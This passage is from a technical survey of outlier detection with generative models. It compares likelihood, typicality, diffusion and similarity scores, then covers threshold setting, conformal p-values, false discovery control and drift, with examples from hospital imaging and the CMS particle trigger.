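Here λ is the highest cosine similarity between the image's features and those of any stored training image, and α is 0.4. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, an image with a similarity of 0.9 gets noise with a standard deviation of about 10, and one with a similarity of 0.7 gets about 31. Noise makes an image harder to predict, so the less familiar image's likelihood falls further. The method assumes that the encoder already gives outliers a lower similarity.

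With a Residual Flow trained on CIFAR-10, the full method raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.026 to 0.992. But the encoder had been trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and its similarity score alone reached 0.995. Similarity alone did at least as well as the full method on nine of the ten dataset pairs. Kim does not claim that the full method beats similarity alone, and presents the results mainly as evidence about how entropy affects likelihoods.

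To test whether the flow helps when similarity is less informative, Kim replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separated the two groups only moderately (AUROC 0.76). The flow trained on house numbers then scored between 0.78 and 0.82 on three sets of outliers, slightly better than the random similarities alone, but its raw likelihood scored at least 0.995 on all three. With a poor similarity measure, the added noise therefore destroyed most of the useful information in the likelihood.

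### Two readouts of a diffusion model

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, combine two measurements from a diffusion model without estimating a likelihood. One is reconstruction error, the squared difference between an image and the model's attempt to recover it after adding noise. The other is sensitivity, which measures how strongly the network's internal features respond to tiny changes in the noisy image. To estimate sensitivity, a program nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, records how one layer's features change, and adds up the variation along the three directions in feature space where they change most. The outlier score is

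S(x) = γ × reconstruction error + (1 − γ) × sensitivity,

with both measurements standardised on held-out ordinary images.

Reconstruction error alone can fail for much the same reason as likelihood. Javid and colleagues prove that, with the best possible denoiser for the ordinary data, the average error on outliers minus that on ordinary data is the sum of two terms. One is the difference in how hard the two are to denoise, each with its own ideal denoiser. The other is a penalty, never negative, for using the ordinary data's denoiser on the outliers. House numbers are so much easier to denoise than CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images that, for models of those datasets, the penalty offset only 18% to 51% of that difference, so the house numbers still had lower average error.

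A small example shows why sensitivity can help. Suppose ordinary values are always −1 or +1, equally often, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The best denoiser returns tanh(y) for a noisy value y. An outlier at 0 has an average squared error of 0.39, compared with 0.45 for ordinary values, so judging by error makes the outlier look more normal. But near 0, a small change in y can change which of the two values is the better guess. The denoiser's sensitivity, measured by its slope, averages 0.61 for the outlier and 0.45 for ordinary values, so it correctly ranks the outlier as more unusual.

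The method assumes that some internal layer responds in this way to real outliers. It chooses the layer without using any outliers, by finding the one that best separates ordinary images from their rotated and flipped copies. This test would work poorly for data with no natural orientation, such as many microscope images.

The method's AUROC averaged 0.897 over 12 dataset pairs, compared with 0.838 for EigenScore, the best of the other methods tested. It used 197 network evaluations per image, while EigenScore used 7,000. Its lowest AUROCs were with a CIFAR-100 model, at 0.544 for faces and 0.657 for CIFAR-10 images.

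### The scores side by side

In the table below, each AUROC column heading lists the ordinary data first and the outliers second. Every method except the batch test scores one image at a time. The figures for raw likelihood and single-image typicality come from *The Signal in the Noise*. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Score | Generative model | Outside data or labels | CIFAR-10, house numbers | House numbers, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, faces | Faces, CIFAR-10 |
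|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | Flow matching | None | 0.105 | 0.980 | 0.496 | 0.728 |
| Typicality, one image | Flow matching | None | 0.790 | 0.954 | 0.421 | 0.688 |
| Typicality, batches of 10 (share flagged, not AUROC) | Glow | None | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Likelihood regret | Variational autoencoder | None | 0.876 | – | – | – |
| Residual test | PixelCNN++ | None | 0.83 | – | 0.97 | 0.85 |
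| Residual test | Linear | None | 0.95 | – | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Noise-vector test | Flow matching | None | 0.946 | 0.986 | 0.671 | 0.910 |
| Feature density | Diffusion on classifier features | Labels for the ordinary data | 0.933 | – | – | – |
| Noise by similarity | Residual Flow | ImageNet classifier | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Similarity alone | None | ImageNet classifier | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
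| Two readouts | Diffusion | None | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.872 | 1.000 |

Small differences between rows mean little because the experiments used different models and settings. Even the raw likelihood's AUROC varies widely. For models trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the outliers, it was 0.026 with the flow that Kim used, 0.105 with flow matching and 0.545 with the diffusion model that Javid and colleagues tested.

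Image size can also distort comparisons between CIFAR-10 images and faces, because the original face photographs are much larger. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images makes them blurry, and a detector can then succeed by recognising the blur. *The Signal in the Noise* cites a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from faces was 0.999 when the CIFAR-10 images were enlarged but 0.502 when the faces were shrunk. It therefore helps to check how the images were resized when a result on such a pair is near-perfect.

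The compressor-based ratio from the previous section is of limited use because it corrects the ranking of house numbers under a CIFAR-10 model but does worse than the raw likelihood when the datasets are swapped. In tests reported in *The Signal in the Noise*, it raised the AUROC from 0.105 to 0.782 in the first case and lowered it from 0.980 to 0.729 in the second. With a model of faces, its AUROC was 0.224 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.077 for house numbers, both worse than the raw likelihood.

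Single-image typicality loses much less in the reverse direction on house numbers, but it is worse than the raw likelihood in both directions on CIFAR-10 and faces. The noise-vector test improves on the raw likelihood in both directions of both pairs, as do the two diffusion readouts when compared with the likelihood results in their own paper. The residual test with PixelCNN++ improves both directions for CIFAR-10 and faces, but the linear version improves only one. Adding noise by similarity also works in both directions, but the pretrained encoder could account for the whole gain.

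CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are harder to separate because their photographs are similar. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, the two diffusion readouts score 0.876 and the feature density scores 0.865. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, the scores are only 0.657 and 0.731, respectively. A likely reason is that a model of 100 varied classes has to cover a wider range of images, including many that resemble the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

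## Setting a threshold and counting false alarms

An AUROC compares inputs in pairs, but a detector in use receives one input at a time and needs a threshold to decide whether to accept it or raise an alarm. The best threshold depends on what an alarm leads to. If the program rejects the input, a false alarm means losing that input. If it sends the case to a person, each alarm takes up some of that person's time. If it warns that a whole stream of data has drifted, it can wait until many inputs have arrived. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring over several time-frames, because a warehouse robot's lighting can fail in an instant, while the plants around an agricultural robot change over weeks.

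A detector that misses most unusual inputs can still give a good warning of drift. *TERMon* (2026) describes a monitor for image classifiers on small devices. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, the monitor flagged 13.6% of house numbers given to a CIFAR-10 classifier. A window of 100 inputs would therefore contain about 1 flag if all the inputs were ordinary and about 14 if they were all house numbers. If flags occur independently, a warning set at five or more flags would go off in about 0.4% of ordinary windows and miss about 0.1% of house-number windows. Neighbouring video frames are not independent, so false warnings would be more common in video. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) uses control charts, a standard tool for monitoring production lines, to flag single medical images and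 to monitor drift.

### Setting the threshold on held-out scores

A tester can set a threshold using only held-out in-distribution inputs, by scoring them and choosing the cutoff that flags the target share of them. With 2,000 held-out inputs and a target of 5% false alarms, the threshold is the 100th lowest log-likelihood. Models usually score training inputs higher than held-out ones, so a threshold set on training inputs would flag too many new in-distribution inputs. The Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues, for example, scored its CIFAR-10 training images about 166 nats above test images on average.

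The target depends on how much harm missed cases and false alarms would each do. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) gives the example of testing food for dangerous bacteria, where a missed case can put someone in hospital. Where a second inspection will catch missed defects, false alarms may matter more, because they waste good products and lead staff to ignore the detector.

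A single threshold can also flag one kind of ordinary input far too often. Physicists at CMS, a particle detector at CERN, used the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder to look for unusual collisions. Collisions with a high total mass are rare, so the autoencoder tends to flag them even if nothing else about them is unusual. The team therefore trained a second network to set a different threshold for each mass, so that about the same share of ordinary collisions exceeds the threshold at each mass (Vami, 2026, *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*). A user could do the same for image brightness or text length, given enough held-out inputs at each value.

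### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns any outlier score into a number with a guaranteed false alarm rate. The held-out inputs used to compute it form the calibration set. With n of them, the p-value of a new input is

p = (1 + number of calibration inputs at least as unusual as the new one) / (n + 1).

If 19 of 999 calibration inputs are at least as unusual as a new input, the new input's p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. Flagging every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less gives a false alarm rate of at most 5%, because a new input from the same source as the calibration inputs is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking.

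This argument holds only if the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but data collected before and after a change of camera are not. The calibration inputs must also not have influenced the score.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so it holds even for a detector that uses raw likelihood and ranks house numbers as less unusual than photographs. That detector would catch almost none of the house numbers. The smallest possible p-value with n calibration inputs is 1/(n + 1), so a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 requires n to be at least 99,999.

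The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. With any one set, the false alarm rate may be higher than the target. With 100 calibration inputs and a target of 10%, it exceeds 15% for about one calibration set in 18. With 1,600 inputs and a target of 1%, it exceeds 1.5% for about 3% of sets. The relative error in the rate is roughly one over the square root of the number of calibration inputs beyond the threshold, so getting a 1% rate right to within about a tenth of its value takes around 10,000 calibration inputs.

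Bates and colleagues also give a correction that raises the p-values enough to make them valid for, say, 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The detector catches fewer outliers with this correction.

Combining the p-values of a whole batch with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms, can cause too many false drift warnings. The method assumes that the p-values are independent, but an unlucky calibration set shifts all of them in the same direction. Bates and colleagues show that a nominal false alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5% when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set. By the same formula, the rate is only about 5.8% when the batch is a tenth as large as the calibration set.

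### How many alarms are real

Suppose a detector receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are outliers. It catches 90% of outliers and has a false alarm rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 outliers and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms are real.

If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, this detector has an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC compares inputs in pairs, so it is the same whether outliers make up half of the data or one input in a million. It also averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. The table shows the same detector at stricter thresholds.

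| False alarm rate | Outliers caught (of 100) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 73 | 99 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 43 | 10 | 81% |

Moving from the 1% to the 5% threshold catches 17 more outliers and adds 396 false alarms, or about 23 for each extra outlier. That is worthwhile only if missing an outlier does more harm than about 23 false alarms.

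This problem doesn't show up in studies with equal numbers of normal and abnormal cases. *Development and multicenter external validation of a deep learning model* tested a classifier for detecting a spinal ligament disease on chest X-rays, with one healthy person for every patient. In that sample, about 98% of alarms would be real. According to the paper, if 1% of people had the disease, screening 10,000 people would find 89 cases and raise 198 false alarms, so only 31% of alarms would be real.

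A user can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of fixing the false alarm rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most r × α/m, where α is the chosen limit, and flags the r inputs with the smallest p-values. For example, with a limit of 20%, it flags 50 of 10,000 inputs only if the 50th smallest p-value is at most 0.001.

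Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure works with conformal p-values even though these all share one calibration set. They tested a variant on several datasets, using a simple non-generative outlier score and a limit of 20%. On credit card transactions, 19% of alarms were false on average and the method caught 68% of frauds. It caught 18% of outliers in measurements from mammograms and almost none in one image dataset. With their stricter p-values, it caught 61% of frauds and 6% of the mammogram outliers. Outliers made up 10% of the inputs in these tests, but frauds are only 0.17% of the full credit card dataset. With so few frauds, the procedure would need much smaller p-values and would probably catch a smaller share.

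### Drift and two-sided thresholds

Suppose that a harmless change, such as a new camera, lowers every log-likelihood by one standard deviation. The threshold was 1.64 standard deviations below the average score of ordinary inputs but is now only 0.64 below, so the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 26%. The table continues the example of 10,000 inputs and assumes that the scores of outliers fall by the same amount.

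| Change in all scores | Outliers caught (of 100) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 495 | 15% | 0.98 |
| Down by one standard deviation | 99 | 2,569 | 4% | 0.98 |
| Up by one standard deviation | 61 | 40 | 60% | 0.98 |

The AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores, and a constant offset doesn't change that order. Upward drift is easier to overlook than downward drift because staff would see fewer alarms, most of them real, and might conclude that the detector had improved. In fact, it now misses 39 outliers instead of 10.

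The examples so far flag only low likelihoods, but images of house numbers score unusually high under a CIFAR-10 model. *FlowGuard* (2026) uses flow matching to detect attempts to copy a network-security model. It flags scores below a threshold but warns that the direction has to be checked for each model and dataset. A two-sided threshold is safer when nobody knows what the outliers will look like. A program can compute one p-value for unusually low scores and another for unusually high ones, then double the smaller. The false alarm rate stays within its limit because each side contributes at most half of the allowed rate.

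Adding a second threshold to flag unusually high scores reduces detection of low-scoring outliers. At a total false alarm rate of 5%, the detector in the example would catch 83% of them instead of 90%. Drift would also still be a problem, since lowering all scores by one standard deviation would raise the false alarm rate to 17%.

### Recalibrating

After harmless drift, the simplest remedy is to reset the threshold using recent inputs, but someone has to check that these inputs are ordinary. Suppose a user wants 1% false alarms and recalibrates on unchecked data in which 1% of inputs are outliers. Many of the lowest scores then belong to outliers, so the threshold is set too low. In the running example, the actual false alarm rate would be 0.4%, and detection would fall from 73% to 61%. Repeated recalibration on unchecked data could also cause the detector to miss a gradual harmful change.

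Another approach keeps the old calibration set but gives more weight to inputs that have become more common. *ConfHit* (2026) refers to versions of the conformal p-value designed for such shifts. The weights are ratios of the new density to the old one, so the user has to estimate a likelihood ratio, which brings the difficulties described earlier. The method also cannot help with kinds of ordinary input that the old calibration set lacks.

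The threshold also needs recalibration after a change to the model or the estimator's settings, because calibration inputs and new inputs are exchangeable only if the program scores them the same way. Recalibration and tests on natural shifts do not cover inputs that an adversary chooses to evade the detector.

### When repeated estimates disagree

Some likelihood estimates vary so much between runs that the same input can fall on either side of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is −10,000 nats, and ten runs on one input average −10,020 with a standard deviation of 42. The standard error is 13 nats, so the average is only 1.5 standard errors below the threshold. A cautious program would abstain, and could then do more runs or pass the input to a person. With 40 runs and the same average, the standard error would be 6.6 nats and the input would be clearly below the threshold.

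A rule like this needs testing on held-out ordinary inputs, with abstentions counted separately from alarms. In the example of 10,000 inputs, if the program abstains on 10% of the 9,900 ordinary ones, a reviewer gets 990 extra cases, twice the number of false alarms.

Disagreement can also serve as an outlier score by itself. *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* used a network that outlines organs on prostate scans, running it repeatedly on each scan with a different random part switched off each time. The average disagreement between runs was higher on unfamiliar scans and separated them completely from familiar ones.

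Models can agree on an input even when it is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* notes that as the training set grows, uncertainty about the model's parameters shrinks, so plausible models agree more, even on outliers. In a small experiment with a three-class image classifier, outlier detection based on this kind of uncertainty got worse as the training data increased. Agreement among repeated likelihood estimates from one model is even weaker evidence that an input is familiar, because the estimates all share that model's errors.

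### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Many people who install an outlier detector want to know whether another system, such as a medical image classifier, will make a mistake, which is a different question from whether the input comes from another source. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates monitors that look for unfamiliar data from monitors that predict a particular model's failures. It cites Guerin and colleagues, who argue that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for failure, because a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones.

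Whether an input is an outlier can be a very rough proxy for whether a classifier gets it wrong. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of ordinary inputs and 20% of outliers, and 1% of 10,000 inputs are outliers. It makes 198 mistakes on ordinary inputs and 20 on outliers. A perfect outlier detector would raise 100 alarms, 80 of them for inputs the classifier got right, and would miss 91% of the mistakes.

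Even asking whether data came from the same source as the training data requires deciding which differences matter. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives the example of training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model that learns the frequency of each breed gives a typical dog a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat. A likelihood threshold would therefore flag dogs before cats, which doesn't help someone looking for other animals. The paper also advises users to decide whether they want to detect a change or cope with it. A hospital that buys a new scanner would usually prefer a classifier that still works to a detector that flags every scan. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) similarly treats an alarm as a sign of novelty that may or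 may not lead to a failure.

Testing for failures directly is possible but requires examples of them. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) studied a system that outlines the liver on CT scans and was already in use at a cancer hospital in Houston. Their best score measured how much five versions of the network disagreed about the liver's surface, and was not a likelihood. They set the threshold on scans from 400 patients, 52 of which the system had outlined badly, and tested it on two other groups.

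| Test scans | Failures caught | AUROC | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 from the hospital's own database | 13 of 13 | 0.97 | 12% | about 22% |
| 100 from its external database | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 23% | about 19% |

The false alarm rate nearly doubled on the external scans, even though the AUROC was higher. The detector ranked the scans almost perfectly, but the threshold no longer suited the scores. The perfect detection rates are also uncertain, since a detector that catches only 80% of failures would catch 13 out of 13 about one time in 18. Bennett and colleagues warn that updating the liver model could make the threshold unsuitable, and that finding enough new failures to reset it is slow when the model rarely fails.

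### Screening hospital scans and particle collisions

Kadhim, Rogowski and colleagues (2026) ran the closest medical test of a generative likelihood in *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies*. They wanted to stop unsuitable MRI scans before other software used them to plan radiotherapy. In one example, a metal hip implant had blanked out part of a scan, and a commercial program that converts MRI into CT images filled the gap with invented soft tissue and left out bone.

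The system turns each image slice into tokens, hides some at random and calculates a transformer's negative log-likelihood for them. It combines this with a measure of how much the image changes when the model fills in hidden tokens, then counts the suspicious pixels to get an outlier score. The pelvic model was trained on scans of 384 prostate cancer patients. At a 5% false alarm rate, it detected 91% of 36 real anomalies, including implants and badly cropped scans, with an AUROC of 0.95.

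These rates are probably optimistic, because Kadhim and colleagues chose the final threshold using the curve for the test scans. There were only about 50 ordinary test scans, so 5% is two or three scans. On brain scans, the AUROC was 0.81, even though the test used the slice with the largest marked anomaly where anomalies were marked. Nobody could select that slice in advance. The study also used past scans rather than screening new patients. If the system kept its pelvic error rates in a clinic where 1% of scans were unsuitable, only about 15% of its alarms would be real, as in the example of 10,000 inputs.

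The CMS experiment uses a related detector daily. Up to 40 million collisions occur there each second, too many to store, so a trigger selects which to keep within a few microseconds. One part of the trigger, AXOL1TL, is a variational autoencoder trained on ordinary collisions. In 2024, according to Vami, the trigger ran only the encoder, so the score was not a full likelihood or even an ELBO. AXOL1TL and a second detector, CICADA, together selected more than four billion collisions that year. Collisions that no other part of the trigger would have kept made up less than 1% of the trigger's total rate.

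The physicists set these thresholds by how many alarms they can store. For CICADA's medium threshold, *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) gives a limit of about 150 extra collisions a second, or roughly one in 270,000. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) reports that the team ran AXOL1TL at five thresholds, from very tight to very loose, and that the alarm rates were stable during data-taking in June 2024.

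Nobody can measure the detection rate for unknown particles, so the team tests the trigger on simulated ones. In 2025 the team replaced AXOL1TL's encoder score with the squared reconstruction error. *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation" LHCP26, 20/05/2026* (2026) compares the old and new versions by the share of simulated signals each keeps at a given total trigger rate. This measure is more relevant to a trigger than an AUROC.

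Full flow likelihoods have so far taken too long to compute for these triggers. Tahseen, Clarke Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Normalizing Flows for Real-Time Anomaly Detection at the LHC*, train small, fast models to imitate a large flow's likelihood. *Distillation of a Normalising Flow into a Compact Symbolic Expression* (2026) replaces the flow with a short formula and reports detection at false alarm rates from one in 100 down to one in 100,000. At the strictest rate, only the most extreme scores pass the threshold, so a fast model has to be accurate for those scores. A small average error over ordinary collisions does not guarantee this accuracy.
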